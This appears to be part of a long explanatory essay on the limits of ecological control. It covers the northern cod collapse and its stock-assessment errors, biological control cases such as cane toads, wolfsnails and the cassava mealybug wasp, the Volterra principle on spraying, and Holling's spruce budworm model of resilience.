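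Taking the maximum sustainable catch every year leaves no room for error. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the carrying capacity K is 3 million tonnes and the growth rate r is 0.3 a year, so the maximum is 225,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 1.5 million. If managers set a fixed quota 10 per cent too high, the catch exceeds what the stock can replace at any size. The stock loses only about a sixth of its weight in the first ten years, which a noisy survey could easily miss. It then shrinks faster and faster, and after 27 years there are no fish left.

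In 1977, the year Canada took control of the cod, the fishery scientist Peter Larkin published an "epitaph" for maximum sustained yield. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters summarise his case in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation*. He argued that fishery scientists had been unable to control how, where or how much people fished, and that this had wiped out some local groups of cod, herring, salmon and other fish. A stock usually contains several such groups, some of which breed more slowly than others. Under a single quota for all of them, boats can fish out the slow breeders while the total still looks healthy. Larkin also concluded that a maximum calculated from a fishery's past catches could not be sustained.

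From 1983, Canada aimed to fish northern cod at a rate below the one that gives the largest catch from each young fish. At this target rate, known as F0.1, a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much to the catch as it would in a barely fished stock. The target was a share of the stock instead of a fixed tonnage, so the quota should have shrunk whenever the stock did.

This safeguard works only if managers know how many fish there are. In the made-up stock above, taking 15 per cent a year would hold the stock at 1.5 million tonnes. If managers always overestimated the stock by two-thirds, they would actually take 25 per cent a year, and it would settle at 500,000 tonnes. If they always believed it was twice its real size, it would dwindle to nothing.

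### How the scientists counted the cod

Nobody can count cod directly, so the scientists worked backwards from the catch. If boats caught 200 fish from one generation during a year and 1,000 were still alive at the end, then about 1,440 must have been alive at the start, allowing for natural deaths at the assumed rate. Repeating this step gives the size of that generation in each earlier year. The method works well for fish that have already died, but it needs a starting figure for the ones still alive, and the next quota depends on that figure.

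The scientists used two measures of cod abundance. Research ships towed a trawl through the area each autumn and counted the catch. The other measure was commercial boats' catch per unit of effort, such as the tonnes landed for each hour of trawling.

Commercial catch rates are a risky guide to the size of a stock because skippers don't fish at random. The offshore trawlers mostly worked in winter, when cod gather in dense shoals to spawn. As a stock shrinks, boats can still find the remaining shoals and fill their nets, so catch rates may fall more slowly than the stock. If catch rates vary with the square root of stock size (an exponent of 0.5), a stock cut to 10 per cent of its former size still gives 32 per cent of its former catch rate. Anyone who assumes that catch rates are proportional to the stock will then overestimate it about threefold.

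Northern cod catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Baird and colleagues later concluded that this was partly because the fleet had become better at fishing. The research surveys always gave lower estimates of the stock than the catch rates did. The scientists had no basis for favouring either, so they usually settled on a number about halfway between.

In 1986 the survey figure rose sharply. The stock could not have grown that quickly, but the scientists had reasons to distrust the low figures from the two previous years. The bottom water had been unusually cold, which might have kept cod away from the survey area, and the ships had also found fewer of some flatfish that hardly anyone was fishing. The scientists therefore gave a lot of weight to the 1986 result. Their 1987 assessment put the stock of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes, enough for a catch of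 about 290,000 tonnes in 1988. Later analysis suggested that the 1984 and 1985 survey figures had been too low and the 1986 figure far too high. By 1990 the scientists had cut their estimate of the 1986 stock to about 60 per cent of the earlier figure.

Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire reviewed the assessments in 1996 and found that scientists had repeatedly overestimated the size of the cod stock. Such errors are called retrospective because they become visible only when later data lower the estimates for earlier years. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018), who discuss the review, say one of the main causes of the overestimates was that catch rates rose as the stock declined. They add that overestimates do harm by raising quotas and encouraging people to build too many boats.

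Researchers disagree about how much the catch rates mattered. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* compares estimates from the original approach with estimates based on research surveys alone. It concludes that catch rates inflated the stock estimates in some years, but it finds no evidence that a wrong assumption about how catch rates relate to stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. The square-root example therefore shows how catch rates can mislead managers, but that error may not be the main reason the managers of northern cod were misled. The 1986 survey also did a lot of damage, and its data came from research ships rather than commercial catches.

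By early 1989 the scientists knew about the error. Their revised estimate implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for that year at the F0.1 rate, less than half the previous quota. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, which was supposed to keep the stock at its current size. Boats caught about 250,000 tonnes.

### Overfishing or cold water?

When the minister closed the fishery, the government said the decline was "due primarily to ecological factors". The winter of 1991 had been very cold and icy, and surveys had found far fewer cod than scientists expected. A sudden rise in natural deaths would explain the shortfall.

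Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers challenged this explanation in 1994. They showed that the cold and ice of 1991 were not unusual by the standards of 1800 to 1950, when the stock had supported catches of about 200,000 tonnes a year. Surface water off St. John's did look exceptionally cold in records that began in the 1940s, but at depths of 50 metres and more, 1991 did not stand out. They also used commercial catch rates to argue that the cod had declined gradually, and that fishing alone could have caused it. (Catch rates are weak evidence that a stock is healthy, but a fall in them is harder to explain away.)

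Myers and Cadigan then tested statistically whether there had been a sudden die-off. Standard methods assumed that a survey's errors for different ages of fish were unrelated. But a trawl that catches too many three-year-olds usually catches too many four-year-olds as well, because the weather or the crew's handling of the net affects the catch of both ages. Under the standard assumption, the data appeared to show a large jump in natural deaths in 1991, but they also implied that the stock had just grown to three times its mid-1980s size, which was not credible. When Myers and Cadigan allowed for related errors, the jump was no longer statistically significant and the decline appeared to begin in 1985.

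Adding data from 1993 made the result less clear, because the model then showed a significant rise in natural deaths from 1991 onwards. Myers and Cadigan distrusted this rise because the 1993 catch was poorly sampled and the model fitted badly. In every version of the model, fishing had been heavy enough to cause a collapse by itself.

Two papers by Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman ruled out another explanation, a shortage of young fish. *Why do fish stocks collapse?* found no drop in the number of young fish joining six Canadian cod stocks before they collapsed, although a fall of 20 per cent would almost certainly have shown up. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* found very high fishing mortality before 20 cod stocks reached their low points. It also concluded that even the depleted stocks could have produced plenty of replacements, which is evidence against a threshold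 below which cod can no longer breed successfully.

But the case for natural deaths has become stronger since the 1990s. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that the rate of natural mortality rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, which would kill about 92 per cent of the fish in a year without any fishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, had collapsed in 1991. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) found in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* that the cod also shifted south in the early 1990s, and that the pattern was not just a result of boats fishing out one local group after another.

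Natural mortality in a model like this includes every death not attributed to fishing, so some of the peak may come from fish that crews caught but did not report. The department's model allows for unreported catches, though probably imperfectly. However, the spawning stock kept falling until 1995, three years after the closure, which fishing can hardly explain.

The two explanations are compatible. In the department's own model, fishing killed more cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, and the spike in natural deaths came afterwards. Hutchings accepts that cold water may have worsened the collapse, because a small population is more vulnerable to a bad year. Holling made a similar argument about the lake trout of Lake Michigan, but the evidence for the cod is better, since the stock had survived comparable cold in the nineteenth century, when it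 was much larger.

Hutchings also describes resistance to research on overfishing inside the fisheries department, where he worked from 1992 to 1995. Only one of 26 papers in a journal supplement on the department's main cod research dealt with fishing mortality. In 1995, a week before a conference, a senior official tried to stop one of Hutchings's co-authors from presenting their finding that seals had not triggered the collapse. The official then allowed the talk but barred handing out copies. Hutchings was a party to these disputes, but an internal report from 1993 records similar complaints from the department's own scientists.

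### Thirty-two years of waiting

The minister announced the closure as a two-year moratorium. His press release included a graph forecasting that the spawning stock would grow about tenfold by 1994. According to Hutchings, the head of the department's cod research programme later told him that nobody had peer-reviewed the forecast. The head also said that when other scientists objected, they learned it was too late because the graph was already in the minister's briefing material. The commercial fishery did not fully reopen until 2024, though the government allowed limited inshore fishing in most of the years between.

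The cod did not recover quickly, even though fishing mortality has been below 0.05 since 2004. Natural mortality has averaged 0.47 since 1995, more than twice the rate that scientists assumed in the 1980s. The department attributes most of the natural deaths since 2010 to the scarcity of capelin. Jake Rice, a fishery scientist, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that icy water from a stronger Labrador Current may also have slowed the recovery.

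Decades of heavy fishing may have made cod mature earlier, because when boats catch most fish before they grow old, those that breed young leave more offspring. *Life history consequences of overexploitation to population recovery in Northwest Atlantic cod* estimates that lowering the age of maturity from six years to four can cut a population's annual growth by 25 to 30 per cent, because early breeders die sooner and fewer of their eggs hatch.

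The spawning stock grew from 2010 to 2016, stalled, and then rose from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026. The department now estimates a 70 per cent chance that the stock is in the "healthy zone", the best of three categories. Quotas have risen faster than the stock, from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) puts the total harvest rate, including the 2026 quota, at 12 per cent, slightly below the rate managers intended in 1977.

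Part of the improvement comes from a change of definition. The healthy zone starts at 80 per cent of the stock size that would give the maximum sustainable yield, so the department still uses the concept that Larkin rejected. Scientists have repeatedly lowered their estimate of that size, and the department concedes that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the amount of fish would justify. The healthy zone now begins at roughly 475,000 tonnes of spawning cod by the department's figures, about 40 per cent of the lower end of the 1977 rebuilding target. A lower benchmark is reasonable if the sea can no longer feed as many cod, but it also makes it easier to accept a permanently smaller stock.

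Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) goes further and denies that the new status reflects any meaningful increase in cod, which is hard to reconcile with an estimated rise of 60 per cent in two years. The fishing union FFAW-Unifor (2026) welcomed the assessment because it matched what its members had seen on the water. Their reports deserve some weight, but they are similar to the catch rates that misled scientists in the 1980s.

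The estimate is still uncertain. Fishers have returned fewer tags from marked fish than expected, although catches have risen, and this conflict led to repeated revisions of the estimated stock size. The department stabilised the model by leaving out all tagging data since 2020, but it has not found the cause of the conflict. Leaving out the data doesn't appear to have been a way to justify larger quotas, because the low returns implied that a smaller share of the stock was being caught and so, for a given catch, that there were more fish. There is also no direct count of the recreational catch, and the 2025 survey was incomplete.

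The charity Oceans North (2026) wanted the government to hold total removals at the 2025 level of 42,867 tonnes until the growth had lasted longer. At that level, the department projects a 36 per cent chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026. The chance rises to 44 per cent at about 64,000 tonnes, which is close to what the new quota and other fishing will probably add up to. The chance of the stock falling back into the lowest category rises from 3 to 5 per cent. These risks are modest if the model's estimate of the number of fish is right and capelin stay as plentiful as they have been lately.

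### Too much control or too little?

The cod collapse does not fit Holling and Meffe's account very well. Canada did have a narrow target, one main tool and coastal towns that depended on the catch. But its scientists kept surveying the stock almost every year, revised their methods and found the error themselves. Managers tried to control people and hoped that the fish would respond as expected. They did not make the stock less variable, as a fire service does to a forest when it puts out every small fire.

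The government had reasonable control over how many tonnes of cod were landed. Reported catches stayed fairly close to the quotas, exceeding them by only about 6 per cent in 1989. But the government had very little control over what share of the stock was caught, because it based the quotas on an estimate of the stock that was badly wrong.

Trust in the estimate explains the quotas up to 1988, but not the quota for 1989. Ludwig and colleagues, writing a few months after the closure, offer a reason for it, which they call the ratchet effect. In good years people invest in boats and fish plants, and in bad years they ask the government to protect the jobs that now depend on them, so fishing expands easily and rarely shrinks. A quota of 125,000 tonnes would have halved the catch at once, while one of 235,000 postponed the losses and required only that the stock hold steady.

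Ludwig and colleagues also argue that scientists agree too late to restrain exploitation. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on an ocean, and natural swings hide the effects of overfishing until they are severe. A slow decline could mean that a large stock is producing little surplus or that a small one is producing a lot, and scientists can't tell which until fishing eases and they see how quickly the fish return. The industry has reason to oppose that test, since it loses income immediately and may gain nothing. They therefore advised governments to act before scientists agree, and to prefer policies that are reversible and still work if the science is wrong.

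The history of the cod supports much of what Ludwig and colleagues argue. Researchers were still arguing about the cause after the stock had collapsed. But in 1989 the government's own scientists had agreed on a much lower figure, and it made too little difference. Ludwig and colleagues allow for this too, noting that farmers kept irrigating dry land long after people knew that it ruined the soil. Their broader claim, that people "inevitably" overexploit resources, is too strong. They themselves describe record salmon catches in Alaska after 30 years of letting more fish spawn, and managed fisheries worldwide have a mixed record.

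Management probably did not leave the cod worse off than no management would have. Before 1977, when quotas did not limit catches, fishing mortality (F) was close to 1 and the stock was shrinking. Canada's limits then allowed the stock to grow for several years, and without them it might well have collapsed sooner. The best counterargument is that confident forecasts led people to build a larger fleet than they otherwise would have, which made it harder to cut the catch. *High cod catches could have been sustained in Eastern Canada for decades* (2021) describes a model in which the stock could have supported catches of about 200,000 tonnes a year if the authorities had let it rebuild in the 1980s. This estimate measures how far management fell short of what was possible, not whether it did worse than no management.

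Walters and Maguire suggested closing large areas of sea to fishing, which relies less on knowing the number of fish. If a third of the cod live where fishing is banned, a bad estimate cannot put that third at risk. But cod move, and an area closed based on where they lived in the 1980s might have been nearly empty after they went south.

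## What happens when one species is brought in to control another?

In most attempts at biological control, in which people release or encourage a living enemy of a pest, the enemy dies out or has little effect on the pest. About one in ten introductions of insects against other insects has controlled its target, and some have done so for decades at almost no further cost. Fewer than one in a hundred of the species released against weeds have seriously harmed other plants. The notorious disasters mostly involved predators with broad diets, which officials released after little or no testing. A bad release is also harder to correct than a bad fishing quota. A government can close a fishery, as Canada did with cod, but it may be unable to remove a released species, as Australia has been with cane toads.

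### Cane toads in Queensland

The cane toad is a large, poisonous toad from Central and South America. People brought it to Australia to control native beetles whose larvae eat sugar cane roots. Queensland's growers had already tried light traps and shaking beetles out of trees, and by 1899 people had collected more than 50 tons of beetles in the Mackay district alone, according to *Australia's Amphibian Apocalypse*. Sugar scientists in Puerto Rico then reported good results with toads. In 1935 Reg Mungomery, a Queensland government entomologist, brought about a hundred toads from Hawaii, and his colleagues released the toads' offspring in the cane fields.

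Nobody tested what else the toads would eat or what would happen to animals that ate them. There was little organised opposition to the release, although How It Works' *Why are cane toads such a problem in Australia?* claims that many scientists advised against it. The best-known objector was Walter Froggatt, a retired entomologist, whose protests led the federal government to ban further releases for less than a year. The title of Live Science's opinion piece, *Everyone Agreed*, is closer to the truth. Most experts favoured the release, so politicians were not overruling them.

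The usual explanation for the failure is that toads and beetles seldom met. The larvae live underground, the adults feed high in trees, and young cane gives toads little shelter during the day. *A famous failure* (Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, 2020) was the first study to evaluate the effect on the crop, and it found no significant rise in sugar production after the release. It suggests that the toads may even have helped the beetles by eating ants and poisoning monitor lizards, both of which prey on the beetles. Rats and mice can eat toads safely, so they may have multiplied and eaten more cane.

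Shine and colleagues think these indirect effects probably outweighed any benefit from the beetles that toads did eat. If so, the release backfired in the strict sense, since growers would have had more sugar without it. But sugar production also depends on rainfall, prices and the area planted, and the lack of a significant rise is consistent with a small loss, a small gain or no effect. The release clearly failed, but the evidence that it left growers worse off is weaker than the release's reputation suggests. The damage to wildlife was severe, but it was a side effect.

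The toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres of Australia, according to *Choose your meals carefully*. They spread slowly south along the coast and quickly west through the tropics, where the front sped up from about 10 kilometres a year in the early decades to more than 50 by the 2000s. Toads at the front breed with others that have travelled just as far, so each generation there tends to inherit the traits of fast travellers. Toads from different parts of Australia now differ in body shape, physiology and behaviour, and *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* cites experiments in which many of these differences persisted in young raised in captivity. Tests in 1935 could not have measured traits that the toads evolved later.

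Cane toads do most of their harm by poisoning the animals that try to eat them. Yellow-spotted monitors, large lizards of the tropical north, declined by more than 90 per cent in places where toads arrived. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted lizards at 45 sites and found no sign of recovery at most of the sites with toads, even after up to 80 years. Lace monitors on the east coast were largely unaffected in the long run, perhaps because they had more kinds of food to choose from. Freshwater crocodiles declined sharply in some rivers and hardly at all in others.

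Many surviving predators avoid toads. When researchers offered toad flesh to both kinds of monitor, lizards in areas with toads refused it, while many in areas the toads hadn't reached ate it. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that crocodiles at sites with toads also learned to refuse them and began hunting almost entirely in the water. Avoiding toads keeps individual animals alive, but it doesn't necessarily restore their numbers, as the yellow-spotted monitors show.

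Some fears proved exaggerated. *Frogs in the spotlight*, a 16-year survey of a tropical floodplain, found that none of the native frogs it focused on had become less common by the end, although toads had arrived partway through. Crows and kites flip toads over to avoid the poison glands, according to BlueSci's *Something to declare*. But nobody published a survey of the harm to Australian wildlife until 1975, 40 years after the release, so biologists have had to infer much of what happened from later invasions further west.

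### The rosy wolfsnail and the Partula snails

The rosy wolfsnail did more lasting damage. Officials released this predatory snail, native to the Americas, on Tahiti in 1974 and neighbouring Moorea in 1977 to control the giant African snail, a crop pest. The islands also had dozens of species of *Partula*, small tree snails that biologists had studied for decades as an example of evolution. Most of these species lived on only one island and bred slowly.

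Wolfsnails hunt by following slime trails, including up trees. *Extinction accounts* (Gerlach, 2026) estimates that the wolfsnails on one hectare of Raiatea could eat more than 45,000 tree snails a year, while the highest tree snail density before the invasion was under 37,000 per hectare. Most tree snail populations disappeared within two years of contact. Nobody monitored the first two releases, and by the time biologists surveyed Moorea in 1980, the wolfsnails had spread beyond the release site. *Deconstructing an infamous extinction crisis* (Haponski, Lee and Ó Foighil, 2019) reports that 11 of the 18 *Partula* tree snail species on Tahiti and Moorea disappeared from the wild. Five of the 11 survived in captivity and six are extinct.

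The wolfsnail's broad diet made it especially dangerous. A predator that lives on one species usually starves before eating all of its prey, but one with other food can stay numerous while it eats a rare species to extinction. The wolfsnail caused extinctions and brought little benefit. Cowie's *Can snails ever be effective and safe biocontrol agents?* found no demonstration that wolfsnails control the giant African snail anywhere.

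A few *Partula* populations survived, mostly on high ground or in scattered patches, and the wolfsnails have since become much scarcer. Gerlach thinks *Partula* and wolfsnails can now coexist in some places. Conservationists have re-established one *Partula* species in the wild from a captive population that had once fallen to four snails.

These cases fit Cox's panacea path better than Holling and Meffe's account, because that account starts with success and the toads and wolfsnails never succeeded. People took cane toads to more than 40 countries, according to *Methods for invasive species control are transferable across invaded areas*, and wolfsnails to islands across the Pacific and Indian Oceans.

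### A beetle in California and a wasp in Africa

In the 1880s the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, was killing citrus trees in California. Albert Koebele, an entomologist with the US Department of Agriculture, went to Australia to look for its natural enemies. He found the vedalia beetle, a small ladybird that eats almost nothing but the scale, and sent home a few hundred in late 1888 and early 1889. The beetles multiplied so fast that by the end of 1889 the scale was no longer a serious problem. Green Methods' *The History of Biocontrol and IPM* credits the beetles with saving the state's citrus industry. A parasitic fly from Australia also helped, and the two insects have kept the scale scarce for most of the time since.

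The cassava mealybug reached central Africa from South America in the early 1970s and spread across the continent, destroying up to 80 per cent of the crop in badly affected fields. Some 200 million people relied on cassava as a staple. A team led by the Swiss entomologist Hans Herren traced the pest to Paraguay, found a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in the mealybug, and tested the wasp in quarantine. The wasp was first released in Nigeria in 1981. It established itself in more than 20 countries and reduced the mealybug to a minor pest in most fields. Jürgen Zeddies and colleagues later estimated that the benefits over 40 years were at least 200 times the cost.

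Neither the beetle nor the wasp eradicated its target. A specialist enemy dwindles along with the pest and multiplies again if the pest recovers. This negative feedback makes a specialist useful and limits the harm to other species.

### Why spraying can increase a pest

Spraying can interrupt this feedback. The mathematician Vito Volterra worked out why in the 1920s, while trying to explain why predatory fish made up a larger share of Adriatic catches when the First World War reduced fishing. His model, with spraying added, is:

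dN/dt = rN − aNP − hN

dP/dt = eaNP − mP − hP

N is the number of pests and P the number of predators. Without predators, pests multiply at rate r. The attack rate a determines how many pests each predator eats, and each pest eaten leads to e new predators. Predators die naturally at rate m, and spraying kills both species at the same rate, h.

Predators hold steady only when their births match their deaths, which requires eaN = m + h. Pests hold steady when r = aP + h. The equilibrium numbers are therefore:

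N = (m + h)/(ea) and P = (r − h)/a

Suppose m = 0.2, ea = 0.002, r = 0.5 and a = 0.01. Without spraying, the populations hold steady at 100 pests and 50 predators. If spraying raises h to 0.1, they hold steady at 150 pests and 40 predators. The pest population grows by half even though the poison is equally deadly to both species. Predators that die sooner must eat faster to replace themselves, so their numbers hold steady only when pests are more common. This result is called the Volterra principle.

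The principle describes long-run averages. Spraying reduces the pest at first, but in this model both populations then rise and fall in cycles that average out to their equilibrium numbers. Very heavy spraying still works, because once h exceeds r the pests die faster than they can breed. The principle also requires a predator that depends on the pest, since one with other food can survive without more pests. Insects with this dependence are the safest to release, but it also makes them among the easiest to disrupt by spraying.

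California's citrus growers found this out in the late 1940s, when they began using DDT against other insects. It killed the vedalia beetles but did little to the cottony cushion scale, which broke out again in the San Joaquin Valley. The scale came back under control after growers changed their spraying and brought in more beetles. In an experiment, the entomologist Paul DeBach then sprayed citrus trees with light doses of DDT. The DDT killed the parasitic wasps that attack another pest, the California red scale, which became many times more numerous than on unsprayed trees nearby. In both cases DDT harmed the pest's natural enemy more than the pest, so the effect was stronger than in Volterra's model.

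DeBach's experiment is better evidence that control can backfire than anything in the history of wildfires or cod, because it compared sprayed trees with unsprayed ones and measured the pest that the spray was supposed to reduce. Whether spraying backfires depends on whether natural enemies were already keeping the pest's numbers down, so the experiment doesn't show that it usually does.

### The same moth in Australia and Florida

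By the 1920s, prickly pear cacti from the Americas had overrun some 24 million hectares of eastern Australia. Scientists imported *Cactoblastis cactorum*, an Argentine moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the pads, and began releasing it in 1926. Most of the dense stands had collapsed by the early 1930s, and farmers moved back onto the land. The moth attacks many species of prickly pear, but Australia has no native cacti, so its broad diet did no harm there.

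In 1957 authorities released the moth on Caribbean islands to control native prickly pears that farmers considered weeds. By 1989 it had reached Florida, either on its own or on imported nursery plants. In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, Suckling and Sforza (2014) classed its effect on one rare Florida cactus as "massive", the highest of five grades. They thought it likely to attack about 87 native cactus species, though it was too early to tell how badly most would suffer.

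The moth was the same in both places, so its safety depended on which plants it could reach, including those in neighbouring countries. The Caribbean releases were legal, but *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) argues that the authorities should have expected the moth to reach the United States.

### How often releases succeed, and how often they do harm

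BIOCAT, a database of insects that people have introduced to control other insects, covers 6,158 introductions up to 2010. The best comparable figures for weeds come from Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues (2018), in *Biological control of weeds*, who analysed a world catalogue of releases up to 2012. Both sources count a release as a clear success if people afterwards needed little or no other control:

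| | Against insects | Against weeds |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions or releases | 6,158 | 1,555 |
| Became established | 33% | 63% |
| Clear success | 10% | 14% |

The chance of controlling a given pest is higher than the chance that a single introduction will succeed, because people often try several enemies in several countries. Introduced insects have controlled 172 of the 588 insect pests in the BIOCAT database, or 29 per cent, in at least one place. For weeds, Schwarzländer and colleagues found some control in 66 per cent of cases, counting each weed in each country or region separately. They used a looser standard, which included moderate or patchy damage to the weed.

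These success rates are probably too high. Researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, and a pest population that crashes soon after a release may recover later. Much of the evidence is also weak. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* describes a review of more than 425 papers on insects released against weeds. Fewer than 3 per cent of the papers met the reviewers' standards for study design.

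Serious harm to other plants is much rarer than failure to control the weed. Hinz and colleagues found that 60 of 457 species released against weeds, or 13 per cent, had attacked other plants in the field. That count includes brief feeding by insects that had run out of the weed. Suckling and Sforza looked for lasting damage and found that only four of 512 species, or 0.8 per cent, had reduced populations of other plants. Landcare Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts* points out that minor attacks may go unreported because few people look for them. Biologists would probably notice a native plant disappearing, though.

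The harm rate of under 1 per cent covers only species released against weeds, and nearly all of those species are insects, mites or fungi. BIOCAT covers only insects. The main databases therefore leave out the worst predators, such as cane toads and wolfsnails, so these figures are not evidence that releasing another toad would be safe. The harm done by cane toads is also weak evidence about the risk of releasing a beetle that eats a single plant.

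The figures also mostly exclude indirect harm. In North America, researchers released gall flies to control spotted knapweed, an invasive plant. The flies ate almost nothing else and became very numerous, but for decades they did little to reduce the weed. Deer mice ate the larvae through the winter and multiplied. The extra mice ate more native seeds and raised the local prevalence of hantavirus. A specialist that fails to control its target can do harm by staying abundant and feeding other animals.

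### Testing what an insect will eat

Before releasing an insect to control a weed, researchers now test its host range, meaning the plants it can live on. In a no-choice test, they shut the insect in with one plant species at a time to see whether it can feed, breed and complete its life cycle. The results show its fundamental host range, which is every plant it could use if it had to. The insect usually uses fewer plants in the wild, and these make up its realised host range. To find out which they are, researchers also offer the insect a choice of plants and survey what it eats in its home country. They can't test every plant, so they start with the weed's closest relatives and move on to more distant ones.

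Until about 1960, researchers planning to release an insect against a weed either did no tests or checked only that the insect would spare crops. Over the next three decades they tested more relatives of the weed, but usually ones from the weed's native region. They did not routinely include plants native to the country of the planned release until about 1990.

The thistle-head weevil shows why it matters which plants are tested before a release. In the 1960s, researchers considering the weevil for use against invasive thistles in North America tested only one native species from the group most at risk, and checked only whether adult weevils would feed on it. After its release in the United States in 1969, the weevil spread to several native thistles, including Pitcher's thistle, which was already threatened. Population models predict that the weevil will hasten the extinction of Pitcher's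 thistle.

Species released to control weeds became less likely to attack other plants as testing improved. Hinz and colleagues found that the share of releases that led to such attacks fell from 14.8 per cent before 1960 to 5.3 per cent in 1991 to 2008. The share of species that kept up the attacks even where the target weed was absent fell from 12 to 1 per cent. Regulators also became stricter over the same period, so better tests may not explain all of the improvement. Recent releases have also had less time to cause problems, so the figures probably exaggerate the improvement.

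The cases that went wrong provide stronger evidence. Of 132 cases of attacks on plants other than the target, researchers had predicted 70 or could have predicted them from what they knew. In another 58, nobody had tested the plant. In only four cases did an insect attack a plant that had passed a test, and none of those attacks did significant harm. Downie (2023) draws a different lesson from the cane toad, warning anyone who wants to introduce an alien species that "the consequences are hard to predict". That is true of a generalist's effects on a whole ecosystem, but a specialist's diet is much easier to predict if researchers test the plants it might eat.

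Tests can also be too cautious, because a caged insect may eat plants that it would ignore in the wild. South African researchers wanted to use a leaf beetle against an invasive nightshade, but in the laboratory the beetle also developed on aubergines and several native plants. A regulator who looked only at these tests would have rejected it. But nobody had ever recorded the beetle as a pest of aubergines in its home range, where they also grow. South Africa released the beetle, which now heavily damages the weed, and researchers have recorded only one attack on another plant, in a private aubergine patch.

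Scientists were slower to test insects that attack other insects, which are harder to rear and often less well known. Van Driesche and Hoddle (2016), in *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity*, examined what is known about the hosts of 158 species introduced since 1985 and found that later introductions tended to be more specialised.

### Why a bad release is hard to undo

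A released species reproduces and spreads without further help, even if people no longer want it. By contrast, a fire service can change its policy the next summer, and a sprayed orchard may recover once the spraying stops. Suckling and Sforza note that this ability to spread unaided is both the main risk of biological control and its main advantage. African farmers did not have to buy more wasps every year, but Florida has no way to return the moth to Argentina.

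Released species also do not always stay where people put them. Of 468 species released against weeds, 76 spread to countries where nobody had released them. People may therefore have to live with the results of a release that another country approved.

Eradication is sometimes possible if the population is still small and confined. Mexico wiped out *Cactoblastis* on two Caribbean islands within a few years of finding it there, and conservationists have cleared rats and goats from many islands. But eradication depends on finding the animals early, and the first surveys after the toad and wolfsnail releases came too late. Australians have worked hard to trap and collect toads, yet *Exploiting intraspecific competitive mechanisms to control invasive cane toads (Rhinella marina)* reports that the invasion "has continued unabated". Removing adults alone does little, since one female can lay thousands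 of eggs at a time.

An agency may never be able to undo the release of a harmful insect, so it is worth spending more on tests beforehand than it would before a policy it can reverse. If it wrongly holds back a useful insect, it can still release it later, though the pest will keep doing damage in the meantime. Herren's team put the wasp through quarantine before releasing it, even though each year of delay meant another year of ruined cassava.

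## Why might holding a system steady make it fragile?

Holling thought many failures of control happen because managers who hold an ecosystem steady also lower its resilience, or capacity to absorb disturbance. Mathematical models show how this could happen. A danger can build up slowly while the system looks calm, or a controller may be able to reduce one kind of disturbance only by increasing another. But each model rests on assumptions that many real systems don't meet, and none shows that control does more harm than good. The experimental evidence is limited and mixed.

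### The budworm model

Holling's main example in 1973, the spruce budworm, later became the subject of one of ecology's best-known models. Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, separated the parts of the forest that change quickly from those that change slowly. Budworms can multiply several hundredfold in a few years, while a fir takes 7 to 10 years to replace its foliage and can live for more than a century. They therefore worked out what the insects would do in a forest that stayed the same, and then let the forest grow. The equation for the insects is:

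dB/dt = bB(1 − B/K) − cB²/(a² + B²)

B is the number of budworms per acre, b is their growth rate when food is plentiful, and K is the number the foliage can feed. The last term is the number that birds and other predators eat. Birds mostly overlook a rare insect, learn to look for it as it becomes common, and eventually can eat no more. The most they can eat is c, and they eat half of that when B equals a.

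Measuring the budworms in multiples of a (so that x = B/a) leaves only two numbers that matter. The population holds steady where:

r(1 − x/k) = x/(1 + x²)

The left side is the growth rate per budworm and the right side is the rate at which predators kill each one. Here r = ab/c, which compares how fast budworms breed with how fast birds can eat them, and k = K/a, which is the food limit. The death rate has the hump shape that Holling described in 1973, with its peak at x = 1. With k set at 10 for illustration, the steady states are:

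| r | Low state | Threshold | Outbreak state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.32 | none | none |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 3.69 | 5.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 7.32 |
| 0.6 | none | none | 7.93 |

As r rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the low state hardly moves, but the threshold falls by almost half. The budworms would have to multiply eightfold to escape their predators when r is 0.4, but only threefold when it is 0.5. Anyone counting insects would see little sign of this change. Once r passes about 0.56, the low state disappears and the population climbs to the outbreak state without any outside shock. Lowering r slightly won't end the outbreak, because the outbreak state persists until r drops below about 0.38.

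Forest growth raises r. Birds search for budworms branch by branch, so as the trees grow, the same number of budworms is spread more thinly and becomes harder to find. The birds' total appetite per acre stays the same. This makes r proportional to the area of branches, while k does not change. Ludwig and colleagues estimated k at about 300 in the real forest, which puts the critical value of r close to 0.5. They estimated r at 0.99 for a fully mature forest, so in the model an outbreak becomes inevitable when the forest reaches about half its full branch area.

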